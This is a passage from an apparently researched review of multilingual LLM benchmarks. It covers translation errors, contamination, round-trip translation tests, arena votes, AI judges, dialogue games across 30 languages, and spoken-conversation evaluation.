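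A scoring fault can also change which model looks best in a language. With the original scoring script, the smaller Gemma 3 model beat the larger one by 28.8 points in Bengali. After the corrections, the larger one led by 5.6 points.

### What translation errors cost

MGSM is one small test. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates more generally how much translation errors lower scores. It uses exams that the program DeepL translated from English into 20 official languages of the EU. Eight models answered the questions in English and in translation, and other AI models flagged the translation errors. In a French exam, for example, "Wrong" as a moral judgement had become *faux*, which means factually false. A Slovenian maths problem had metres where the English had feet, which made the expected answer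 wrong.

The researchers then compared translations with and without marked errors, adjusting for the language, the exam, the model, faults in the English text and whether the model had solved the English original. Models were 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had at least one marked error, depending on which AI model had marked the errors. Among questions that a model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 marked errors in the translations behind 63% of the answers, and accuracy on those answers was 6.76 points lower on average. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 4.3 points on the whole exam.

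If a model scores four points lower on a machine-translated exam in a European language, translation errors alone could be the reason, but they could hardly explain a gap of 18 points. Translation errors may lower scores more in languages that translation programs handle less well, such as Amharic, which the study did not cover.

The estimate is rough, because the AI models often disagreed with professional translators about where the errors were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 and the other three scored between 0.13 and 0.23. The result is also only a correlation. Sentences that are hard to translate may be hard to understand in any language, and adjusting for the English answer may not fully remove that effect. But all four models' marks led to similar estimates, and a program built to check translations gave a similar, though smaller and less certain, one.

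Translation errors matter much less for choosing between models. Thellmann and colleagues predicted how each model would have scored without them. The predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order because the errors lowered all the scores about equally.

### Questions separated from their answers

Multiple-choice exams can go wrong in another way if software translates the question and the answer options separately. Winogrande, an English test of common sense, has sentences with a gap to fill, like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because ___ is too big", with the options "the trophy" and "the suitcase". In French, *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so "big" has to be *grand* for the trophy or *grande* for the suitcase. If the software uses *grand*, a model can pick the trophy from grammar alone, without considering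 size, but if it uses *grande*, the grammar points to the wrong answer.

*Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) found related faults in existing exams. Global-MMLU's questions and options were translated separately with Google Translate, and in languages such as Ukrainian they don't always fit together grammatically. The researchers instead gave a language model the question and all its options in one prompt. In their main method, the model produces several translations, ranks them several times with the list in a different order each time, because it tends to favour certain positions, and then corrects the best one.

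Researchers translated four exams into up to eight languages of eastern and southern Europe, and tested mid-sized models on the old and new versions. Scores were higher on the new versions, by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande, 2.4 on ARC (school science questions), 1.6 on HellaSwag (choosing the best ending to a passage) and 0.9 on MMLU. The average gain ranged from 1.4 points in Bulgarian to 3.9 in Greek.

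Yukhymenko and colleagues treat the higher scores as evidence of better translation, but a translation that gave away answers would raise scores too. A direct comparison of the texts is better evidence. An AI judge preferred their Ukrainian version of MMLU to Global-MMLU's on 8,750 questions, preferred Global-MMLU's on 2,016, and rated the rest as ties. Machine translation has limits even with this method. On the Bulgarian version of Winogrande, models scored higher on an older translation made with the help of professionals.

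### What the exam measures

A translated maths exam mostly tests maths, even if the translation is perfect. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that the multilingual exams companies use to show progress measure reasoning and factual knowledge much more than skill in a language. They tested three large open-weight models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. All six versions took INCLUDE and MT-AIME24, a translated set of competition maths problems. The researchers then compared the models' rankings on these exams with their rankings on English tests of the same skills and on LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' replies.

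| Multilingual exam | Correlation with an English exam on the same skill | Correlation with users' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-AIME24 (maths) | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge) | 0.83 | −0.26 |

The versions that reason at length scored more than 20 points higher on the maths exam, but users rated them about the same as the others or lower. A reader who chose a model for French by its translated maths score would mostly be selecting for skill at maths.

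The researchers also sorted by hand the mistakes that the reasoning version of Qwen3 made in 11 languages. On the maths exam, most were errors of logic or calculation. In French, Russian and Thai, all of them were, so none of the mistakes in those languages came from misunderstanding the problem. Like many models, it nearly always reasoned in English, so even its mistakes in logic happened in English.

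Six versions of three models is a small sample, and versions of the same model have much in common. With six items, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The hand-sorted errors come from a strong model and from languages with plenty of text, where understanding the question is seldom the difficulty.

The argument applies mainly to comparisons between models. If one model takes the same exam in English and Swahili, its maths skill doesn't change, so a large difference in its scores has to come from the language or the test. GPT OSS 20B solved 99.6% of the corrected MGSM problems in English but failed nearly a fifth of them in Swahili, which poor arithmetic can't explain.

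It is harder to compare the size of that gap across models. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that the usual measures of how well ability carries over from one language to another also rise when a model simply gets better in English. They propose a score that adjusts for this and apply it to 20 models on three multilingual exams. By this score, models have clearly improved over time. Larger models carry over their abilities better than small ones, but the difference is smaller than expected, and small models still carry over some ability.

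### Translating there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues propose testing language skill directly with round-trip translation. A model translates an English text into another language and then back into English. If the meaning has changed, the model got at least one of the two translations wrong. Nobody has to write a reference translation, and the judge only has to compare two English texts.

Their test, Lost in Translation, has 200 English texts, from academic abstracts to slang. To make the test harder, they send each text through a chain of four languages and then back to English. One chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. An AI judge takes off 1 point for slight awkwardness, 5 for a significant change in meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning. A text passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100. The table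 shows the percentage of texts that passed in chains the researchers class as high-, medium- and low-resource.

| Model | High | Medium | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 67.7 | 46.5 | 0.2 |

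Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 are 15.7 points apart in the first column and 58.2 points apart in the last. For languages with little text, the test therefore separates models much better than the corrected MGSM does.

The chains make it hard to say which language caused a failure. Qwen3 does not officially support Quechua, and if it garbles a text in Quechua, the meaning is lost before the text reaches Spanish, which Qwen3 handles well. Errors also add up over the five translations in each chain. If a model kept the meaning intact 90% of the time at each step, and failures at different steps were independent, only about 59% of the texts would survive. Gemini's 59.2% in the low-resource chains is therefore compatible with quite good translation at each step. Qwen3's result is too low to explain this way, unless it fails almost completely at one of the languages in each chain.

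An accurate translation back into English also doesn't prove that the text in between was good. A model could write stilted Hausa with the wrong level of politeness and still turn it back into the original English. The researchers checked for this with 60 more texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and other difficulties, and the models ranked in much the same order as on the main test. When they inspected the translations, strong models had often carried an awkward phrase through to the final English instead of repairing it. That makes hidden errors less likely, but nobody asked Hausa speakers whether the Hausa was natural.

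The best evidence for the method is its agreement with LMArena, again with a correlation of 0.94. But that comparison tested one language at a time, without chains, and covered only seven languages, all with plenty of text (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish). It also used the same six versions of three models. It is unknown whether the scores in the Swahili or Guarani chains match what speakers would say. Translation is also only one use of a language, and Burkert and colleagues found that a model can translate competently and still miss grammatical errors.

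### Leaked questions

Any public exam can end up in a model's training text, because people post the questions and answers online and crawlers copy the pages. Researchers call this contamination. The model may then repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out.

If English exam questions leak into a model's training data, its scores in other languages can rise too. A model that has learned the answer to an English question may recall it when asked in Swahili, even if it has never seen the Swahili text. *OWL* (2025) tested this kind of recall with passages from 20 books. Some passages were new translations into languages such as Yoruba, Setswana and Tahitian, so the model could not have memorised them in that form. GPT-4o still named the book and its author 69% of the time. When asked to fill in a character's missing name, it succeeded only 6% of the time. Models seem to recognise a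 text across languages much more easily than they recall its exact details, and a multiple-choice exam often needs only recognition.

The clearest experiment with exams measured the opposite direction, from other languages into English. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two models on translated exams, including the answers, and then tested them on the English originals. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters originally scored 63.8% on MMLU in English. Its score rose to 80.6% after training on the Spanish translation, 66.2% after the Japanese one, and 98.0% after the English exam itself. On MathQA, a maths exam, its score rose from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%, depending on the language of the translation. But on ARC, training on the Korean translation lowered its score from 60.8% to 46.2%, perhaps because the translations, which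 the model had made itself, were poor.

The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues cites the experiment by Yao and colleagues as evidence that English leaks raise scores in other languages, but the experiment did not measure that. That experiment and the one with books make the effect likely, but they don't show how large it is.

Yao and colleagues also trained their models until they had almost memorised the exams, which is far more exposure than an accidental leak would give. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that scores rose substantially when whole exams were added to the training text of its French and English models late in training. It describes leaks this intense as unlikely in ordinary pretraining.

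FLORES-200, a translation test, consists of the same sentences in some 200 languages. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) describes how a model trained on some of the test's language pairs can also score too high on others that share the target language. For example, if a model has memorized the Swahili sentences while translating from French, it can reproduce them when the source is German.

Leaks are hard to find. Most methods look for exact wording, and the ones Yao and colleagues tried missed nearly all of their translated leaks. Their own check replaces the wrong options in each question with right answers to other questions. A model that understands the questions should find this version easier, because many of the new options are absurd. A model that has memorised the answers will recognise every option as the right answer to some question and may get confused. Most of the open-weight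 models they checked gained 12 to 28 points on MMLU, but Microsoft's Phi-2 gained only 1.2. Phi-2 may have memorised the exam, but its score on the original was about what guessing would give, so it may have been unable to do either version.

Uppadhyay and colleagues checked whether seven recent models had already seen the questions in nine tests by comparing their scores on the original questions and on paraphrases. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably seen it. They found signs of this in 45.5% of the combinations of model and language for MGSM, and in 1.7% for Global-MMLU, below the 5% or so that chance alone would produce. But this check probably misses models that saw the questions in English. A model that remembers an English question would do equally well on its Swahili translation and on a paraphrase of that translation, since it saw neither wording. The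 paraphrases are also less reliable in low-resource languages, so finding no gap in those languages is weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions.

Leaks can make a language gap look larger or smaller. If the English exam has leaked and the model's memory of the answers doesn't carry over to other languages, only the English score rises and the gap widens. Peter and colleagues suspect that some of the high English scores on MGSM come from this. If the memory does carry over, scores in the other languages rise too, and a model can seem to know a language better than it does.

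### How much testing relies on translation

These faults would matter less if most languages had several independent tests. The 51 benchmarks in the audit together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. When each language in a dataset is counted separately, 56% of the versions were translated from English, 36% were native, and the rest were partly adapted. Translations made up only 35% of the datasets, because the average translated dataset covers more languages than a native one. The tests that cover the most languages therefore mostly have the faults described above.

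The audit reports that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, though its count of 48 such languages out of 219 comes to 22%. Either way, dozens of languages have no second test to confirm a result or reveal that a mistranslation or leak has spoiled the first. A single test also covers little of what using a language involves, and most low-resource languages have tests for only one to three kinds of task.

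Native tests are least common for the languages with the fewest resources, where they are most needed. About 20% of the pairs for these languages were native, compared with about 40% for the languages with the most resources. However, sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of native tests of any region, because researchers built tests for African languages from scratch. Europe and East Asia depend most on translated tests. Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, but only two were in the audit.

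Companies seldom use the native tests that exist. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the reports for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that 35% gave no results on any multilingual test. Only three reported checking for leaks, and none of those three looked for leaks across languages. The most popular multilingual tests, INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, each appeared in only four of the 23 reports. Someone comparing two chatbots in Swahili will therefore rarely find that both companies published a score on the same test.

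## How is the ability to hold a conversation compared across languages?

Conversation is harder to score than exam questions, which a program can mark in any language because each has one right answer. In a conversation, the model has to find its own words, each reply depends on the ones before it, and two very different replies can both be good. Researchers therefore either have native speakers, the public or another AI model judge the replies, or set a task that a model can finish only by communicating. Some of these methods can rank several models in one language but can't measure how much better or worse one model does in another language.

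### Ratings by native speakers

The most direct method is to have native speakers read conversations and score them. Gawande and Singh (2026) did this for nine Indian languages in *IndicTalk*. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write both sides of conversations about news stories, mixing English with the Indian language as many bilingual people do when they text. Each language had one set of conversations in its own script and one in Latin letters. Two or three graduate students, all native or highly proficient speakers, read ten conversations from each set and scored them from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, engagement, how natural the mixing felt, and overall quality.

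In eight of the nine languages, readers gave conversations a higher overall score in the native script than in Latin letters. Kannada conversations scored 4.3 in Kannada script and 3.0 in Latin letters. The exception was Hindi, which many people type in Latin letters.

Readers can notice stiff or odd phrasing that no program checks for, but their scores are hard to compare between languages. Marathi scored 4.4 in its own script and Odia 3.6, either because the model writes better Marathi or because the Marathi readers were more generous. Readers' standards vary widely, as the Czech readers in the web-text audit by Oepen and colleagues showed. Ratings work better for comparing several models in one language, because the same readers can score all of them without knowing which is which.

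Human ratings of conversations are expensive to collect. Testing nine models in 30 languages, with 100 conversations each and three readers per conversation, would take 81,000 ratings. Most studies collect far fewer, and with ten conversations per model in each language, a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance.

### Votes in public arenas

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, collects many more opinions by letting the public vote. A user types a message, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. On its scale, a model rated d points above another should win this share of their contests:

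1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 8 points about 51%.

Arena's users ask whatever they like in their own words, so translation errors don't affect the questions. But some languages get far more votes than others. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.24 million votes on its main text leaderboard and 1.01 million on its Russian leaderboard, about 11% as many. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 51,497 votes in French, about 1.1% of the 4.72 million on LMArena's main leaderboard ten days earlier.

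The French votes covered 176 models, and each vote compared two of them, so the average model had about 585 votes, compared with about 5,100 in the Russian list. The top French model had 377 votes and a margin of error of 33 points either way, so its true position could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd. The top model on the main leaderboard had 13,801 votes and a margin of 7 points. Margins shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of votes, so a model with 100 votes in a smaller language would have a margin of about 64 points, which is more than the 48 points between the first and fifteenth models in Russian.

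Arena ratings only compare models with each other, so they can't measure how much a model's ability differs between languages. If every model were equally worse in Russian, the Russian ratings would stay the same. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rating of 1,549 in Russian and 1,527 on the main leaderboard, but this doesn't mean it is better at Russian than at other languages.

The Russian list is useful for choosing a model to use in Russian, though it doesn't differ much from the main one. The same four models lead both. Claude Opus 5.5 is fifth on the main list and ninth on the Russian list, where it is only 10 points behind fifth place.

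When a leaderboard ranks chatbots by public vote, nobody controls who votes or what they ask, and researchers can't repeat the test under the same conditions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with more models and more contests on the leaderboard tended to have higher scores. Large companies may build better models, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the rankings are unfair.

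### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that grades replies, usually using a scoring guide and a reference answer. It can grade thousands of conversations cheaply, but it has to be good at the language it is grading.

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested LLM judges in English, Spanish and Basque on two sets of scored replies. The first, FLASK, has 2,000 items, each with three human scores. For the second, RECON, GPT-4o wrote replies meant to deserve each mark from 1 to 5. Both sets were in English, so the researchers machine-translated them into Spanish and Basque, and professional translators corrected RECON. The table shows the correlation between several judges' marks and the human scores in FLASK, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

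| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Command A | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.2 agreed with people most closely in all three languages, but its typical error was still about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus, which were trained specifically for judging, did worse than the general models and agreed with people least in Basque.

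These figures do not measure how well a judge can tell good Basque from bad. The people who scored FLASK read the English replies, and the researchers reused those scores for the translations. A judge that marked a reply down for a clumsy translation would therefore look less accurate. This may be why GPT-5.2 agreed with people slightly more in Basque than in Spanish, even though far more text exists in Spanish.

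Agreement was much higher on RECON, where GPT-5.2 reached 0.84 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.70 in Basque. But those correlations partly measure how closely one AI model agrees with another. Zubiaga and colleagues trained Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, on 100,000 scored examples that GPT models had generated in English, and on their Spanish and Basque translations. The 70-billion-parameter version improved from 0.75 to 0.83 on RECON in Basque, but its agreement with people on FLASK fell from 0.42 to 0.34. With each round of training, it gave the top mark more often.

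The language of the scoring guide also mattered on RECON, where judges did better when the guide stayed in English and only the question and reply were in Spanish or Basque. On FLASK, the guide's language made little difference to the correlations.

Gawande and Singh also had two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, score 500 conversations from each of their 18 sets. Averaged over the nine languages, people gave 3.9 to the conversations in native script and 3.4 to those in Latin letters. Gemini gave 4.3 and 4.2, and GPT-OSS gave 4.0 to both, so the AI scores showed little or none of the half-point gap in the human scores. GPT-OSS was scoring conversations it had written itself, though Gemini scored them even higher.

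The researchers ranked the languages by quality, and the human ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with GPT-OSS's and 0.47 with Gemini's. The published averages reproduce these figures only for the nine native-script sets. With nine languages, correlations of this size could be due to chance, and the human averages are uncertain too. The two AI judges agreed with each other more than with people (0.75 on the same sets), so a second AI judge is not a good substitute for a human check.

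### Two copies of a model

Another approach measures whether communication works, without judging how it sounds. In *MuG-Eval*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with information the other needed. They tested eight models in 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources.

The first task is a version of Twenty Questions. One copy of the model receives a hidden word, such as *embe*, Swahili for "mango". The other sees a list of 100 Swahili words and asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions in Swahili, which the first copy answers in English with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Seven questions would be enough if each one halved the list. In the second task, one copy has a passage, and the other has a multiple-choice question about it and can ask up to ten questions. In the third, one copy uses the target language to describe a short Python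 program, and the other has to rebuild the program from the description.

A program checks the result, so the tasks need no judge or model answer. It also fails any task in which the messages are in the wrong language. The table shows the percentage of hidden words found in the first task.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium | Low-resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 | 44.8 |
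| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.1 | 70.6 | 66.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.1 | 53.9 | 40.6 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 16.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B found the same number of words in English, but Gemini found more than four times as many as Qwen in the low-resource languages, which include Hausa, Sinhala and Yoruba. All the models had the same words to find and the same number of questions, so this difference comes from the models.

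A model's score can drop for reasons other than how well it knows a language. In the programming task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.9% in English, 84.4% in the medium-resource languages and 74.6% in the high-resource ones, though it is unlikely to know a medium-resource language like Lithuanian better than a high-resource one like German. Breaking the task's rules can lower a score. For example, a description fails if it copies more than 20 characters of code in a row.

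Song and colleagues read 160 of GPT-4o's conversations in English and Korean to find out why games failed. In Twenty Questions, the copy asking the questions was usually at fault, often because its questions ruled out few words or it guessed too early. Failures in the reading task usually happened because the copy with the passage drew a wrong conclusion from it. The pattern was similar in both languages.

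The test could in theory run in the 2,102 languages that its language-identification program can recognise. Reading passages don't have to exist in all of them, because the copy of the model that is given the passage can read it in another language. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini read passages in five widely used languages instead, the ranking of the 30 languages stayed fairly similar (a rank correlation of 0.71).

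But like round-trip translation, the method can't detect bad writing that the model understands, such as questions in broken Yoruba. The answers are also in English, so in two of the three tasks only one copy of the model writes in the target language. The researchers did not have speakers of all 30 languages check the conversations.

### Dialogue games in 30 languages

Hakimov and colleagues used the same principle on a larger scale, with newer models. Their test has 14 games and covers the 24 official EU languages plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In Taboo, one player describes a word without using certain related words. In the Reference Game, a player describes one item so that a partner can pick it out from similar ones. In Hot Air Balloon, two players agree on what to throw overboard, and in Clean Up they sort objects into the right places. Other games involve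 negotiating, guessing words and navigating a map described in text.

A program called a game master gives each player its instructions, checks that every reply follows the rules, and works out whether the players succeeded. It ends the game if a reply breaks the format. Each of nine models played 400 games per language, or 380 in Chinese, which has no five-letter words for Wordle. The total was about 108,000 games.

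The score multiplies two percentages, both averaged over the 14 games:

score = games played to the end (%) × quality of those games (%) ÷ 100

In Irish, GLM-5.2 finished 76.4% of its games with an average quality of 53.0%, so its score was 76.4 × 53.0 ÷ 100 = 40.5. In English, it finished 88.4% with an average quality of 74.3%, for a score of 65.6. If it had finished as many games in Irish as in English, at the same Irish quality, it would have scored only 46.9. Most of the gap between the two scores therefore came from playing worse in Irish, and the rest from breaking the format more often.

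| Model | Average of 30 languages | English | Irish | Maltese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.5 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 53.0 | 68.2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.3 | 50.6 | 16.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 46.9 | 55.6 | 32.4 | 40.1 |
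| Mistral Large 3 | 40.5 | 54.6 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 16.0 | 21.4 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 are commercial models, and the other seven are open-weight. Both commercial models scored higher than every open-weight one in every official EU language, with leads ranging from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish. Chinese was the best language for both GLM-5.2 (71.3) and Qwen3.6 (61.7), which come from Chinese companies, but GPT-5.4 scored higher in Chinese, at 91.3.

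The number of parameters does not explain the models' ranking. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion and scored below Gemma 4, which has about 26 billion. Among small languages, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same in Maltese as in English, but 27 points lower in Irish.

Rankings from the games only partly match user preferences on LMArena. Among the five strongest models in English, the two rankings order eight of the ten possible pairs the same way. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model from Nvidia, was third in the English games but 91st on LMArena. It follows rules reliably, which the games reward, but people don't particularly enjoy talking to it.

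#### Broken games

The commercial models scored lower in some larger EU languages than in Irish or Maltese. GPT-5.4's lowest score in an EU language was 74.1, in Romanian, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 70.0, in Spanish, which has a huge amount of text.

In Clean Up, no model scored above 5 in Spanish or Portuguese, while their English scores ranged from 23 to 100. The Spanish and Portuguese versions of the game are almost certainly faulty. The simple average of Claude's scores in the other 13 games is 80.0 in Spanish and 83.5 in English.

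GPT-5.4's weak results in Romanian come from three games: the Reference Game (where it scored 13), Wordle (8) and Hot Air Balloon (7). Across the other 11 games, it averaged 94.5 in Romanian and 93.0 in English. The Romanian Reference Game can't have been too hard, because Apertus, the weakest model in the study, scored 100 in it. GPT-5.4 probably phrased its replies in a way that the checking program did not accept. Most of its gap between Irish and English also comes from the Reference Game, where it scored 3 in Irish and Claude scored 97. Without that game, GPT-5.4 averaged 90.5 in Irish and 91.3 in English.

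GPT-5.4's nine lowest-scoring languages were the nine in which it scored 30 or less in at least one game. In the other 21, its scores were all between 89.3 and 93.9.

These faults probably come from the game files. GPT-5.2 translated the files from English, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the result, including the patterns the program uses to recognise a valid reply. Native speakers checked only the German, Russian, Chinese, Turkish, Greek and Hungarian versions. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few near-zero results to this recognition step. They ran each language only once, and the models' replies varied somewhat at random, so small differences could be due to chance.

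The English scores aren't a perfect reference either. Gemma 4 scored 17 in the Reference Game in English but over 90 in most other languages, which makes its English total too low and the gaps between English and other languages too small.

#### Web text and scores

The open-weight models scored higher in languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.72). The two commercial models' scores had almost no relationship to the amount of web text (0.03 and 0.06). Irish and Maltese have fewer than 2 billion words each in the two collections of web text that the researchers counted, while English has about 35 trillion.

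Hakimov and colleagues conclude from their results that commercial models do as well in languages with little web text as in those with a lot. That is hard to test because most of GPT-5.4's variation between languages comes from a few collapsed games, which occurred in Spanish and Portuguese as well as in Irish and Lithuanian. These games could easily hide a mild effect of the amount of web text. The 21 languages without a collapsed game are better evidence, since they include Maltese, Latvian and Estonian, and GPT-5.4 scored about 92 in each, the same as in English.

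The researchers also note that Serbian scored higher than Spanish on average (55.8 to 54.5) with a seventieth of the text. But the broken Clean Up game lowered the Spanish average by about four points, more than the gap between the two languages.

The study also tested whether the size of a language's economy explains the differences between languages. It measured this by adding up the GDP of the countries where the language is official, weighting each by the share of its people who speak it. The correlation was positive for all seven open-weight models (0.22 to 0.78) but clear for only two of them, and it was close to zero for the commercial models. Rich economies also produce more web text, so the study can't separate the two causes.

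#### What the games cost

Across all models and languages, the median language other than English cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower. Irish was one of the most expensive. GPT-5.4's 400 games cost $24.70 in English and $53.80 in Irish, while Claude's cost $30.60 in English and $82.50 in Irish. For the median model, Irish cost 2.2 times as much as English and scored 58% as high.

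Part of the extra cost comes from how tokenisers split words. On Wikipedia articles, most models used about 1.4 tokens per word in English and 1.4 to 1.9 in languages such as Spanish, French and German. Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Maltese and the Baltic languages took 2.6 to 3.1 tokens per word. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens per word than the median model, from 11% more in Bulgarian to 92% more in German.

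Hakimov and colleagues paid 22% more to use GPT-5.4 in Finnish than in English, 26% more in Estonian and 34% more in Maltese. They nevertheless conclude that speakers of these languages pay roughly twice as much as English speakers for the same task. Counting tokens per word exaggerates the difference, because Finnish words tend to express more meaning than English ones.

Low costs can also be misleading, because a model that breaks a rule early uses few tokens. Gemma 4 seemed to give the best value in Portuguese and Spanish, with almost twice as many points per dollar as in English. But Clean Up failed in those two languages, which probably made the games shorter and cheaper.

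#### Is parity achievable?

Hakimov and colleagues argue that the commercial models' results prove a chatbot can work equally well in every official EU language. They say that Irish and Maltese are neglected rather than harder to learn, and that the public web does not hold enough text to fix this.

The games support the first part of this for GPT-5.4. Mistakes in the game files mostly push scores down, so it could hardly have scored 92.0 in Maltese without understanding the instructions and playing well. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.8, which lost about 8 points in Irish and 9 in Maltese. Those losses are small compared with the open-weight models', but a single run isn't enough to tell how much of them is real.

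The games test whether a model can finish a task in Irish, which is easier than writing good Irish. GPT-5.4 played against itself, so mistakes it makes consistently would not have confused its partner. It also scored 100 in several games in almost every language, so those games can't show whether it is still somewhat better in English. Unlike Song and colleagues, the researchers do not describe any check that players' free-form messages were in the right language. The Irish instructions also came from an earlier GPT model, and their wording may have suited GPT-5.4 better than an Irish speaker's would have. Having Irish and Maltese speakers read a few hundred conversations would settle most of these doubts.

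The argument about web text is weaker. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-5.4's size or training text, so the model's Irish could come from better filtering of public web pages, or from a larger model getting more help from other languages. The seven open-weight models in the study did not reach parity, but that doesn't prove public text could never be enough. The study also can't show that Irish is as easy to learn as English, since OpenAI may have put more effort into Irish.

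### Spoken conversation

All these tests use writing, but many people talk to chatbots aloud, and a model that handles a language well in text may handle it badly in speech. *Do Multi-turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), from Nankai University and Alibaba, tested six models on the same 354 conversations as text and as speech, in ten languages. The conversations test whether a model remembers earlier details, keeps following an instruction, stays consistent and notices corrections. In one, the user asks for five sticks of butter, changes the order to ten and then goes back to five.

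The text versions have the same wording as the spoken ones, including hesitations and false starts. The models wrote only the last reply in each conversation, and OpenAI's o4-mini marked it against a list of yes-or-no criteria. A conversation counted as a success only if the reply met every criterion. The table gives the percentage of successes in English and the average for the nine other languages (Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese), calculated from the published results.

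| Model | Text: English | Text: other nine | Speech: English | Speech: other nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 61.6 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 49.8 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 46.9 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni | 42.4 | 39.8 | 42.9 | 37.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.7 | 63.9 | 39.8 | 31.6 |

Across the six models, the gap between English and the other languages averaged about 1 point in text and about 5 in speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well in English and the other languages in text, but 6.5 points worse in the others in speech. Its biggest drop from text to speech was in Chinese, which was its best language in text and one of its worst in speech. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was the best model in text and the worst in speech.

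The voices may account for some of this. The English recordings are of real people, while a program generated the speech in the other nine languages. When the researchers replaced the English recordings with generated speech, Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same, but Qwen3.5 Omni lost 4.5 points, about as much as its whole gap in speech. They couldn't run the same check in the other languages because they had no recordings of real speakers. Generated voices are also clearer than most people's, without strong accents or background noise, so real conversations could be harder. All ten languages have plenty of text, so it is unclear how much speech would widen the gap in languages with less, such as Irish or Yoruba.

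Qwen3.8 Omni, which lost almost nothing in speech, comes from Alibaba, one of the institutions behind the study. Its results also changed more than the small average loss suggests. In speech, it failed about one in nine of the memory criteria it had met in text, but met others it had failed in text.

To find where the losses arise, the researchers had each model transcribe what it heard, then replaced the audio with that transcript. Replacing only the user's earlier messages raised Muse Spark's average over all ten languages from 32.4% to 52.5%. Replacing only the latest message raised it to 38.6%, and replacing everything raised it to 58.6%, close to its 64.0% in text. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern with smaller gains. For both models, replacing the earlier messages helped more than replacing the latest one in every language, though it also replaced more audio. The models could evidently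 make out most of the words, but used them less well when earlier messages stayed as audio. A developer can recover much of the loss by having the model transcribe each message as it arrives, which takes some extra processing.

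## How large is the gap in recent models?

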